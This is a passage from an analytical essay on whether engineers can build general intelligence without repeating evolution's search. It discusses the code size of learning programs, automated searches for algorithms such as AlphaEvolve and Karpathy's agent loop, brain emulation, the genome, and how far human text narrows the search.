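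A commenter objected that AlphaZero, given only the rules, had rediscovered centuries of theory in an afternoon, which seemed neither slow nor narrow. The author replied that millions of games are a lot of processing, and that the program chose good moves by using abstractions built up from those games. This is a fair description of how AlphaZero learned, but it also shows that "slow" can mean a few hours. When another commenter asked what "slow" meant, the author admitted there was no rigorous answer. The author argues that there must be some minimum number of steps, but allows that it might be small.

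The post also goes too far when it calls an untrained network completely unstructured. Experiments by Mingard and colleagues show that an ordinary network favours simple functions before training, although someone still has to find an architecture that does this. This preference doesn't amount to knowledge of faces, grammar or gravity, and Gan and Isola's failure with untrained networks supports the author's view that nobody gets that knowledge by luck.

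This supports part of the third premise, that anyone who lacks the knowledge evolution accumulated must search for a working design. Engineers must get the knowledge from somewhere, and no clever starting point removes that need. But they can get it by training a network on data, which is a much more efficient kind of search than the argument assumes. The post doesn't support the fourth premise, because the minimum resources needed for learning could be far less than evolution used. Its author strongly believes that people can build a superintelligence.

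## How people and programs search for new learning algorithms

Before gradient descent can find a network's parameters, someone has to choose the network's *architecture*, the plan by which it combines parameters and inputs, and write its training procedure. Byrnes expects engineers to write both themselves, whereas Baum thought that people could not write the code of a mind. The programs that train language models give some idea of how much code this takes.

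### How much code a learner takes

In *microgpt*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, describes a 200-line Python program that trains and runs a small GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT. The network learns to invent first names from a list of 32,033 real ones. It reads a name letter by letter and predicts what comes next, either one of 26 letters or the end of the name. Before training, it gives the correct next item a probability of about 1 in 27. After 1,000 training steps, which take about a minute on a laptop, the typical probability is about 1 in 11, and the network produces names such as "kamon", "vialan" and "anna".

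One part of the program calculates gradients, using a rule for each of six basic operations, such as addition and multiplication. A second part defines an architecture that alternates between *attention*, which lets the network use information from earlier letters, and a step that processes each position separately. The third part is the learning rule, a version of gradient descent called Adam. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's recent gradients and uses them to set the size of that parameter's next change.

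A 200-line file with 50 characters per line and eight bits per character is 80,000 bits long, a thousandth of Baum's estimate for the mind. Compression would shrink it further.

A practical system takes more code. *nanochat* (Willison, 2025) describes another of Karpathy's projects, about 8,000 lines that train a small chatbot and provide a web page for talking to it. At the same rate, that is 3.2 million bits, which is more than Smith's lowest estimates for the whole human design and within the range in the first premise. The premise may therefore be right about the size of the design, but people can write a design that large.

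These counts leave out a lot of code. Both programs need Python, although it wasn't designed for building minds. The chatbot also uses PyTorch, a large library for training networks, so its 8,000 lines understate the work people have done.

The 200-line program doesn't need PyTorch, but it is extremely slow. Karpathy calls everything it leaves out "just efficiency". Learning from one letter takes about six operations per parameter, so the program's one minute of training takes about 180 million FLOP. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take the same program over three billion years. Hsu pointed out that a short description is of little use if it takes too long to run.

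The line counts also leave out the data. The chatbot learns from about 24 gigabytes of text, 60,000 times the size of its code. Four hours of training on rented computers costs about $100 and produces a model with 561 million parameters that can hold a rather incoherent conversation.

Finally, someone has to choose the settings, such as how far to move the parameters at each step. These add only a few numbers to the code, but finding good values can be expensive. The best values depend on the size of the model and its data, and Karpathy says mistakes in a large training run can waste millions of dollars. Research teams therefore run many smaller experiments first. A short program can also be the result of a long search. Karpathy describes his own, *microgpt*, as the product of a decade of simplifying. A commenter on its code page reports that Karpathy wrote it by hand because he couldn't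 get a language model to do it. The commenter then got an AI agent to write similar versions with only general guidance.

### Nielsen's thousand lines

In the appendix to *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen predicted that nobody would ever find a program of up to a thousand lines that makes a machine think at least as well as people do. He didn't think the evidence settled the matter, and he hoped that intelligence rests on simple principles. But he expected AI to need many powerful ideas, and quoted the mathematician Jack Schwartz's remark that some of the advances might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away".

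The core of a language model now fits in 200 lines of code, a fifth of Nielsen's thousand. According to Karpathy, the large commercial models differ in many details but use the same basic algorithm. Developers also train them further, first to imitate selected conversations and then to learn from scores given to their own answers. Models built on this basic algorithm have resolved famous open problems in mathematics.

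Whether Nielsen was wrong depends on what counts as implementing AI. If the program only has to be capable of learning to think, given enough data and computing power, a thousand lines may well be enough. If it has to run at a useful speed and contain everything it needs, his prediction holds, because the libraries that make it fast are far longer than that on their own. In either case, a short learning program makes Baum's estimate less relevant to engineers.

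### Understanding the problem or searching for a solution

In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) criticised people who hope to build AI without understanding intelligence, for example by copying a brain neuron by neuron or simulating evolution. He accepted that simulating evolution would work eventually, but thought it might need a computer the size of the Moon. He compared these people to alchemists, who struggled because they didn't know chemistry, and wrote that the work became much easier once scientists understood what they were doing.

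Yudkowsky also suggested that ignorance makes intelligence seem impenetrable. People think they know the problem is intractable when they only know they can't solve it yet. This is a good reply to anyone who cites only the number of possible programs.

For example, nobody had to try out millions of programs to find one that calculates gradients, because mathematicians have known the chain rule since the seventeenth century. It gives the rate of change of a complicated formula from the rates of change of its parts, so Karpathy's six rules are enough for any network built from his six operations, whatever its size.

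But understanding may help more with some problems than with others. One commenter replied to Yudkowsky that not every problem need be "amenable to insight", and another said that some systems are just a mass of details. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether people will find them in a reasonable time.

Both sides were partly right. Yudkowsky dismissed neural networks because their supporters couldn't explain how they would produce intelligence. Yet networks that nobody fully understands have become the most capable AI systems. Their engineers understood learning well enough to write the training procedure, which supplied the many details.

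Baum proposed dividing the work differently, with a design tool in which people name the concepts and an automatic search writes the modules that compute them. He thought that people can't see how their own mental modules work, much as someone can use Microsoft Word without knowing its code. But they can name the concept that a module computes, explain why they use it and give examples.

The designer gives the tool some examples of a concept, a test of success and a set of instructions to build with. The tool then searches for a short program that computes the concept. If it finds one, that program becomes a new instruction that people and later searches can use. If it fails, the designer can suggest simpler concepts to build first.

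A small example shows how much this could shrink the search. Suppose a task needs a program of 30 instructions, each chosen from 50 possibilities. There are about 10^51 such programs. If a designer can divide the task into six modules of five instructions each and test them separately, there are only about 1.9 billion candidates for all the modules together. The search must then combine the modules by choosing six steps from the 56 instructions now available, which adds about 30 billion candidates. The reduction depends on the designer choosing the right concepts and having a test for each of them.

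Baum preferred to run the search as a simulated economy, in which parts of a program survive only if they contribute to the result. He thought many other methods would just memorise their examples. He gave neural networks a minor role and suggested in a footnote that something like them might be useful for the early stages of vision.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that people should contribute much less. He agrees with Baum that the contents of minds are too complex to write by hand. But he concludes that researchers should stop trying to build in their own concepts, such as ideas about space or objects, and build only general methods that can discover them. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that keep improving as computers get faster.

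Sutton based this on the history of AI. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision first tried to use human knowledge of the subject, and each time, methods that relied on more computation later did better. He says that human knowledge always helps in the short term, but progress eventually levels off. Researchers miss this because they plan as if computing power will stay the same, even though its cost keeps falling.

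Nielsen objected that the history is less one-sided. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined up to 200 million positions a second, but it evaluated them using about 8,000 features, many of which came from chess experts. One feature, which concerned rooks behind pawns that might soon capture something, was critical in the second game of the match. Nielsen guessed that a program like AlphaZero, which starts with only the rules, would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the computers of 1997. He also pointed out that a researcher can't work out what to do for the next five or ten years from the claim that general methods win "ultimately".

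Sutton's lesson is still a problem for Baum's project, which relied on people to choose the concepts, but less so for the view that insight matters, because somebody has to invent the general methods. Kaplan's account of recent progress, in which better algorithms greatly reduced the computation needed, suggests that such inventions still matter a lot. The question is whether a program can invent such methods too.

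### Finding a learning algorithm by random changes

Attempts to automate this work go back decades. Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* describes *neuroevolution*, which makes random changes to neural networks and keeps the best ones. One difficulty is that the network that performs best now may not lead to a solution. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman showed this with simulated robots in a maze. When they selected the robots that ended closest to the exit, a robot reached it in only 3 of 40 runs, because many got stuck against walls between them and the exit. When they selected robots for behaving differently from the others, one reached the exit in 39 of 40 runs.

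*AutoML-Zero* (2020) went further and tried to evolve the learning algorithm itself. It started with empty programs, changed them at random and periodically selected those that learned best. In the first experiments, the programs had to learn from data labelled by neural networks with random parameters. The search found neural networks trained by gradient descent, a method that people had derived from mathematics.

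The search space was enormous. If each line can be any of 50 operations, there are about 10^34 possible 20-line programs, even before choosing which numbers each operation uses. Good programs were rare, but partly successful ones could lead to better ones, as in Avida.

The method could also improve a known algorithm by adapting it to the task. When the task required a safeguard against memorising, the method added something like *dropout*, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. It shrank the training steps over time when the task required faster learning. People had already invented both techniques, so these results show that random search can find useful algorithms, but not that it can find better ones than people do.

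In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that an automated search using gradient descent had found a better rule for reinforcement learning. One network determined how a population of game-playing networks should update themselves, and the team adjusted it so that the players earned more reward after learning. The resulting rule beat all existing ones on a standard set of Atari video games and also did well on games not used in the search. Because the rule was itself a network, the search could improve it gradually instead of jumping from one written program to another.

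### Letting a language model propose the changes

Other recent systems search among ordinary programs but use a language model to suggest the changes. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, a language model edits a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the better versions become starting points for further edits. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where a method from 1969 takes 49. It also sped up part of the training of Gemini, the model that proposes its edits, cutting total training time by 1%.

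The Darwin Gödel Machine, another system from 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. A coding agent is a program that lets a language model read files, run commands and change code. The language model itself stayed the same. After 80 rounds of rewriting, the agent solved 50% of a set of real programming problems, up from 20%. The system kept many earlier versions as possible starting points, including some that scored worse, because these could still lead to better ones. Stanley and Lehman had a similar reason for not always selecting the robot closest to the exit.

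*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports a similar experiment on training language models. Karpathy gave an AI agent the code for training a small model and let it work for two days. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that made training faster. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, its training time improved by 11%. Tobias Lütke, the head of the software company Shopify, tried the system overnight on a model for his company's data and reported a 19% gain after 37 experiments.

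The code that Karpathy's agent could edit was about 630 lines long, or around 250,000 bits at 50 characters a line. There are 2^250,000 possible files of that size, yet about 1 in 35 of the agent's experiments led to an improvement. Improvements were this frequent because the agent started from a working program and proposed sensible changes to it. *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, from Garry's List, describes another run, in which the agent kept 15 of 83 changes. One of the 15 halved the text processed at each step, so the model could take more steps in the same time.

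A second project by Lütke shows why the source of the changes matters. According to Willison, he used a version of Karpathy's system to speed up existing software for web templates, and about 120 experiments led to 93 recorded changes. One change replaced a slow way of searching text with a faster command called "byteindex". A program that changed letters at random, even in exactly the right place, would need about 5 × 10^12 attempts on average to type those nine letters. Getting the first eight right wouldn't help, because a misspelt command doesn't work. Older methods usually avoid this problem by choosing from a list of valid instructions, but they still choose at random and often need several matching changes at once.

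A language model trained on a lot of code can propose the whole replacement in one step, because it has learned what the command does and which other lines have to change with it. In Levin's terms, the model gives useful edits short descriptions, so a search reaches them early. Control genes do something similar in Baum's account of evolution. The agent can also use the results of earlier experiments to form a hypothesis about what to try next, whereas random mutations don't depend on why earlier ones failed.

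Some critics told Karpathy that he had only rediscovered AutoML, the automated tuning of learning systems that large companies had used for years. He replied that the older searches for network designs were "totally useless by comparison", because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from its experiments and can look things up on the internet. But the critics had a point about the results, because most of the kept changes that Garry's List shows adjust existing settings, such as the number of layers or the size of the training steps. These changes make a known learning algorithm more efficient but don't replace it. Kahn also notes that the agent was improving a much smaller model, not itself.

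### Why nobody had evolved software

In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2018) found no case in which evolution had produced nontrivial software from scratch and without human help. He counted a program as nontrivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. On April Fools' Day in 2016, he had joked online that Google was laying off programmers because software would now evolve by itself. Some journalists believed him and asked for interviews, which made him wonder why the story wasn't true.

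The successes he found were far below that standard. In one project, evolving a program that printed "hi" took 5,700 generations, and evolving one that printed "I love all humans" took about six million. He also cites a review that found no evolved program with more than two nested loops, which are repeated steps inside other repeated steps.

Yampolskiy considered ten explanations. The table shows how each looks in the light of later work.

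| Possible explanation | Yampolskiy's view in 2018 | How it has fared |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers programmed evolution incorrectly | Highly unlikely | No evidence for it |
| The simulations leave out something important | Possible, but nobody had said what | Plausible, since better ways of proposing changes helped so much |
| Nobody can write a good enough test | A serious difficulty, but programmers face it too | Still a limit, as the successes had clear automatic tests |
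| No method can tell whether every program will stop | Time limits solve this | He was right: Karpathy's agent had a time limit |
| Nobody can prove the evolved programs correct | The same is true of most human software | Not a barrier: Lütke relied on ordinary tests |
| Programs pass the test without doing what people wanted | Human software has similar failures | Still a risk with any automatic score |
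| The simulated surroundings are too simple | Doubtful | Not needed to explain the failures with short programs |
| Computers are too slow | The most likely explanation | Weaker, since a few hundred well-chosen trials can be enough |
| Software can't improve by small steps | Possible, and part of his conclusion | Strong for random edits, much weaker for informed ones |
| Darwin's theory is wrong or incomplete | An extraordinary claim | No support, and Avida evolved complex functions |

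His two main explanations are related, because if most small changes to a program break it, a random search gets little guidance and needs a vast amount of computing power. Faster computers would then help only gradually, whereas better proposed changes can enormously reduce the number of trials. The later results suggest poor proposals were the main obstacle.

Yampolskiy challenged other researchers to evolve nontrivial software from scratch without human help. *AutoML-Zero* comes closest because it began with empty programs, although people designed its tasks and operations. AlphaEvolve and Karpathy's agent don't meet his conditions because they begin with working code and use a language model trained on human-written code.

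One of his predictions has held up well. He thought advanced AI was more likely to make software evolution possible than to result from it. Gradient descent did produce capable language models first, and they then made this kind of evolution practical. He expected the AI to judge the programs, but in these systems it mainly proposes them.

### What people still supply

In Karpathy's system, people provide the starting program, the data and a file of instructions on what the agent should try and what it should leave alone. They also decide what counts as success and how long each experiment may run. According to Garry's List, the agent can edit the training code but not the file that prepares the data. Kahn quotes the analyst Janakiram MSV, who reduces the method to a file the agent can change, a single measure to improve and a fixed time limit.

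The measure is the hardest of these to provide for a new kind of mind. Karpathy's agent ran an experiment about every four minutes, and each produced a clear score. He thinks agents can improve anything that can be measured efficiently, or that has an efficient substitute measure, such as the performance of a smaller network. The 11% gain on a larger model shows that such a substitute can work, at least when the two models are similar. But an algorithm that learns slowly at first and reaches a deeper understanding later would do badly in a four-minute test. Byrnes's point about the resources needed to test learning algorithms therefore still applies to the more ambitious ideas.

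Karpathy expects all the leading AI companies to use groups of agents that test ideas on small models and then try the best ones on larger models, with people contributing only "on the edges". He says this is more complicated with a large company's code, but considers the rest a matter of engineering.

Researchers have also tried to automate the choice of problems. Quanta Magazine describes POET, a 2019 system by Stanley, Lehman, Jeff Clune and Rui Wang that evolves two-legged simulated robots together with the obstacle courses they must cross. One robot learned to cross flat ground while dragging its knee. After POET moved it to a course with stumps, the robot had to learn to walk upright, and it was much faster when it returned to flat ground. Clune argues that programs which invent both learners and challenges are probably the fastest route to general intelligence. In POET, though, people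 still chose walking as the challenge.

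## Whether copying evolution's results answers the argument

Hsu thought engineers should avoid the search by using "what nature has already given us". Evolution has produced brains, the genomes that build them, and people who write things down, and an engineer could try to copy any of these. Copying a finished product can take far less work than discovering it. If copying works, engineers can build intelligence even if the fourth premise is true.

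### Copying the brain

*Whole brain emulation* means copying a brain in software. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from simulation. A simulation only has to behave like the brain, whereas an emulation has to do so through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Building an emulation requires recordings of neurons in living animals, a map of the connections between neurons, and a model that fits both and controls a body.

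To make the map, researchers preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The resulting map, called a *connectome*, shows which neurons connect to which.

The fruit fly has the largest brain that anyone has mapped completely. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of a female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, the junctions where neurons pass on signals. A map of a male followed in September 2026. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), it has 166,700 neurons and includes the nerve cord, so researchers can follow signals from the eyes to the legs. Mapping the male took the equivalent of 44 years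 of human labour, even with help from AI. At that rate, a human brain with 86 billion neurons would take about 23 million years of labour.

In March 2026 Eon Systems connected a software copy of a female fly's brain to a simulated body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes the simulated fly walking, turning and grooming its antennae without replaying recorded movements. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals, gradually loses charge, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. But the fly can't form memories, because the model has no rules for changing connections in response to experience.

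An engineer would most like to copy those rules, since they are the fly's learning algorithm. But a connectome records the connections an animal had when it died, not how they changed during its life. Electron microscopy also reveals little about the molecules that determine a connection's strength. Recordings from living animals could fill some of these gaps, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

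The online memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* divides the work into scanning the brain and "functionalization", which means turning the scan into a working model. Functionalization can take much longer than scanning. Researchers published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, and nearly forty years later, models of the worm reproduced only specific behaviours.

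Mapping a whole mammal brain is much further off. The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have reconstructed in full detail is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the reconstructed neurons. Projects under way in 2025 aimed at ten cubic millimetres. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain.

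The cost of mapping a brain has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030 and considers $100 billion enough for a human connectome, but the cost per neuron would have to fall another hundredfold in about five years. The uncompressed images would fill at least a billion two-terabyte drives.

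Hsu's Nautilus essay said computers were increasingly able to simulate a mammal's brain, and he was right about the hardware. A simple model of a mouse brain needs about 10^14 FLOP per second, which a single modern graphics chip can provide, though the model needs several times the chip's memory. The main obstacle is the lack of data about real brains.

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away". The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and notes doubts about whether this is feasible or useful. The project relies on machine learning to find the model, so it still involves a search, which a direct copy would avoid.

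A working brain emulation would answer the argument completely, because engineers would only have to find out which biological details matter. But as of late 2026, the best-known emulation is of a fly brain and can't learn, while AI systems built without copying a brain are resolving open problems in mathematics.

### Reading the design from the genome

The genome seems easier to copy than the brain, but engineers would still have to work out what it builds. It contains far less data than images of a brain, and Hsu noted in 2015 that sequencing one cost less than $1,000. If Hiesinger is right that a genome can only produce a brain through growth, engineers would have to simulate a developing embryo in enough detail for its neurons to connect correctly.

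In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy noted that a zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth. Evolution must have some way of encoding this ability in DNA, but Karpathy said he had "no idea how that works". Even Byrnes, who thinks the genome's length limits how complicated the brain's design can be, doesn't expect anyone to build an intelligent machine by working out what the genome does.

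Hsu's Nautilus essay suggests a way to use the genome without this understanding. Researchers can compare the DNA of many people to find which variants tend to accompany higher intelligence. He expected the method to become much more effective with about a million genomes. Parents could then select or edit embryos, and the resulting people would be better at designing machines. He estimated that combining all the favourable variants would raise intelligence by about 100 standard deviations. This assumes that the variants' small effects keep adding up at levels of intelligence far above those of anyone who has ever lived.

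However, this method can't reveal the design of a mind, because it detects only places where people's DNA differs, and nearly everything that lets a human brain think is the same in everyone. Hsu's plan might produce better engineers, but they would still have to find a design.

### How far text narrows the search

In 2009 Hsu wrote that if Baum was correct, the future might be machine learning guided by "human Mechanical Turk workers", people who do small tasks online for pay. Language models use human knowledge on a much larger scale. They learn from text such as proofs, arguments, stories and computer code, most of which people wrote for other reasons. This text records the results of human thought, so engineers can use those results without knowing how the brain produces them.

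Whether text contains enough information to specify a mind depends partly on how many yes-or-no answers it takes to identify one. Each answer can at best halve the number of remaining candidates, so 80 million perfectly chosen questions could in principle identify one of Baum's programs.

Examples of human behaviour are less efficient than perfectly chosen questions. Suppose each example has a yes-or-no answer, someone draws the examples at random, and at least one of the 2^n candidates gets every answer right. A candidate that is wrong 1% of the time passes a single example with probability 0.99, and m examples with probability 0.99^m. The average number of candidates at least this bad that pass all m examples is therefore at most

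2^n × 0.99^m

The average number of remaining candidates that are right 99% of the time or less falls to one when m is about 69 times n. For Baum's 80 million bits, that is about 5.5 billion examples, even though the number of candidates has 24 million digits. Another thousand examples reduce the average to below 1/20,000, so almost certainly every remaining candidate is right more than 99% of the time.

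Developers of language models have far more text than that. Patel says Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. If each token supplied as much information as one yes-or-no example, that would be about 2,700 times as many examples as the calculation requires. He also calculates that the version with 70 billion parameters can store about 0.07 bits for each token it was trained on. That is about a trillion bits in total, or 13,000 times Baum's estimate.

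Much of the text is redundant, so most tokens narrow the search very little. But only one token in 2,700 has to narrow it as much as an example in the calculation does. A more serious limitation is that the count provides no method for finding a candidate that passes. As with a cipher, the examples may determine the answer without providing a practical way to find it. For text, gradient descent does find good predictors, although no theorem guarantees this.

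The remaining candidates are also good only at predicting text. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent one. The diary contains far too little information to determine the writer's brain.

Even much larger amounts of text contain too little information to specify a particular brain. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token carries at most 17 bits, and its 15 trillion training tokens carry at most 2.6 × 10^14. That is about a quarter of the 10^15 bits needed to list the connections of one human cortex. But an engineer doesn't need to recreate a particular person, and many different networks may be able to reason, just as many different proteins bind ATP. Text may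 therefore be enough to build a new mind, even though the diary example shows that it can't be used to copy an individual one.

### Karpathy's substitute for evolution

Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution". In his essay *Animals vs Ghosts*, he argues that setting a network's billions of parameters takes a great deal of information. Nobody is going to rerun evolution to get it, but documents from the internet can provide enough to avoid starting from scratch. Developers can then train the network further with rewards. He compares the resulting systems to ghosts rather than animals because they come from imitating people's writing.

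At OpenAI he had worked on an agent that had no pretraining and was meant to learn to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, so it almost never earned a reward to learn from. Developers now build such agents on top of language models.

As a rough illustration, suppose a task requires 20 correct actions in a row, with 50 options each time. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in 10^34 attempts. An agent that has learned enough from people to choose correctly 90% of the time succeeds in about 12% of attempts, which gives it enough successes for rewards to improve it.

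Patel objected that evolution mainly supplies an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, since the genome can't list a brain's connections, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed that the genome must involve some "miraculous compression", but said that during pretraining a network both stores facts and develops circuits for solving problems and for learning from its prompt.

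As evidence, he cited research on small networks that learned to continue lists of points on a line. The researchers found signs of a procedure like gradient descent inside the networks. So training a network only to predict what comes next can produce a learner, as evolution did.

Karpathy thinks the stored knowledge may hold models back, because they rely on it too much. He would like to remove most of it and keep a "cognitive core" that can still reason and solve problems. If anyone manages this, the core might be the closest thing yet to the compact program Baum described.

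### What Zador thinks is missing

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory who worked on the genomic bottleneck experiment, thinks AI lacks the innate abilities that a genome provides. Nautilus' *Why AI Needs a Genome* (2021) reports his argument that most animals learn little because they are born knowing what to do. Bees can pollinate and flies can escape a swatter with hardly any practice. Even human children, who learn a great deal, start with circuits that are ready for language.

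He contrasted this with an AI system that needed 10 million labelled pictures. A child would have to ask what something was every second, day and night, for nearly four months to get as many labels. (The article says a year, but a year has over 31 million seconds.)

Zador proposes giving AI a compressed set of rules, like a study guide that reduces a novel to its main plot and themes. In one experiment, a student in his laboratory gave an artificial network part of the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, covering about two dozen neurons. The network learned to swim much faster than one without this wiring. This shows that engineers can copy a useful part of an evolved design without emulating the whole brain, at least for a simple movement.

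Zador made these criticisms in 2021, and pretraining has since resolved part of them. Gan and Isola's experiments with random changes showed that a pretrained model is no longer a blank network when it starts a new task. But it gets its head start from vast amounts of text rather than a short set of rules. Text may also be a poor source for abilities that people can't put into words, such as keeping their balance or recognising a face. If words are labels for modules people already have, as Baum holds, a machine trained on text might learn the labels without the modules. The models' success in mathematics makes this hard to believe for reasoning, but it could still be true for movement and perception.

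### Sutton's case against imitation

Sutton thinks learning from people is the wrong foundation. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, he said that language models learn what a person would say, whereas an intelligent system has to learn what will happen when it acts. He considers goals essential to intelligence and doesn't count next-token prediction as one, because the prediction changes nothing in the world. Without a goal, he argued, there is no right answer for the model to know.

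He also denied that animals learn by imitation. Infants wave their hands and move their eyes without being shown how, and squirrels learn about the world without going to school. He thinks that if researchers understood a squirrel, they would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

Patel replied with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting a seal in the Arctic takes more steps than anyone could work out alone, so young people have to copy their elders before they can make improvements. Sutton accepted the example but considered such learning a small addition to trial and error.

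Patel also argued that imitation gives a model reasonable first attempts, some of which succeed, so that it can learn from experience. He pointed to models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a system can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world by observing them.

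The many mathematical results in 2026 support Patel's view that imitation is a useful starting point. They also contradict Sutton's argument, as reported in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*, that generative AI can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own outputs. But Sutton's distinction between mathematics and the physical world still matters, because proofs are quick to check, while a new drug or a new way of running a school may take years to test.

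Sutton has since taken a more moderate position on what people contribute. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he says there is "nothing wrong with prior knowledge". He considers language models both a success and a failure by the standard of his *Bitter Lesson*. They improved greatly because they could use more computation, but they will eventually run out of human text, and they stop learning once people start using them. His remaining disagreement with Karpathy is mostly about how far a system can go if it starts from human knowledge.

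### The narrow form of the argument

Language models learned from data produced by people, whose brains had already evolved, so their success doesn't show that engineers could have built anything similar without that data. The third premise is about engineers without evolution's knowledge, and the engineers who built language models had access to a great deal of it. A sceptic can therefore drop the claim that nobody can build an intelligent machine and argue only that nobody can build a general intelligence without training it on what evolved minds have produced.

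AlphaZero is the best-known evidence against this narrower claim, because it learned to play Go without seeing any human games. The reinforcement-learning rule that Oh and colleagues found also came from automated trials in games rather than examples of human play. These systems show that a machine can acquire sophisticated knowledge for itself when each practice attempt takes few resources and the machine gets feedback on whether it succeeded.

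Many other tasks don't offer such good conditions. Khurram Javed, who founded Oak Lab with Sutton, told Sequoia Capital that realistic simulators need teams of engineers to build them and correct their mistakes. If someone wanted a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, experts would first have to work out how to simulate the problem. Go doesn't need this work because its rules are complete, but for other tasks a simulator can bring human knowledge back into the training even if the machine never sees a person do the task.

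Sutton and Javed therefore want agents to learn from the real world and build their own simulators. Practice in the real world is slower, but not always impossibly slow. A robot that needed a minute per attempt would take about nine years to make as many attempts as AlphaGo Zero played games, but a thousand robots that shared what they learned would take less than four days. Learning this way works less well when each attempt takes a year, is dangerous or has no clear measure of success. So AlphaZero's success can probably be repeated on short tasks with reliable scores, but it is much weaker evidence that machines could learn to run a company or do original biology.

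The narrow claim is empirical only if it is about the data and examples a machine learns from. A sceptic might object that even AlphaZero depended on evolved minds, since people invented Go and wrote the learning algorithm. But by that standard no machine built by people could count as evidence against the claim, so it would be true by definition.

The claim also credits evolution with knowledge it didn't produce directly. Human text contains calculus, chemistry and the rules of grammar. People developed much of this knowledge over a few thousand years, using brains that changed little in that time. A machine that learns calculus from a textbook avoids repeating centuries of human research, but that research was a much smaller search than the one that produced the brain. Nobody has separated the contributions of evolution and human research, so we can't tell from the success of language models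 how much of their ability depends on innate features of human minds.

No one has shown that human data are necessary, either. Developers use text because it is plentiful and works well, so they have had little reason to spend as much on systems that do without it. Oak Lab may provide a better test. According to The Decoder, it aims to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts of power. If such an agent became generally intelligent without human examples, the narrow claim would be false.

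Even then, engineers would need to succeed only once. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that he expects people to copy trained robots and let the copies continue learning, instead of training each new one from the beginning. The copies would start with what the first robot had learned, so engineers would not have to repeat the search without human data for each new mind.
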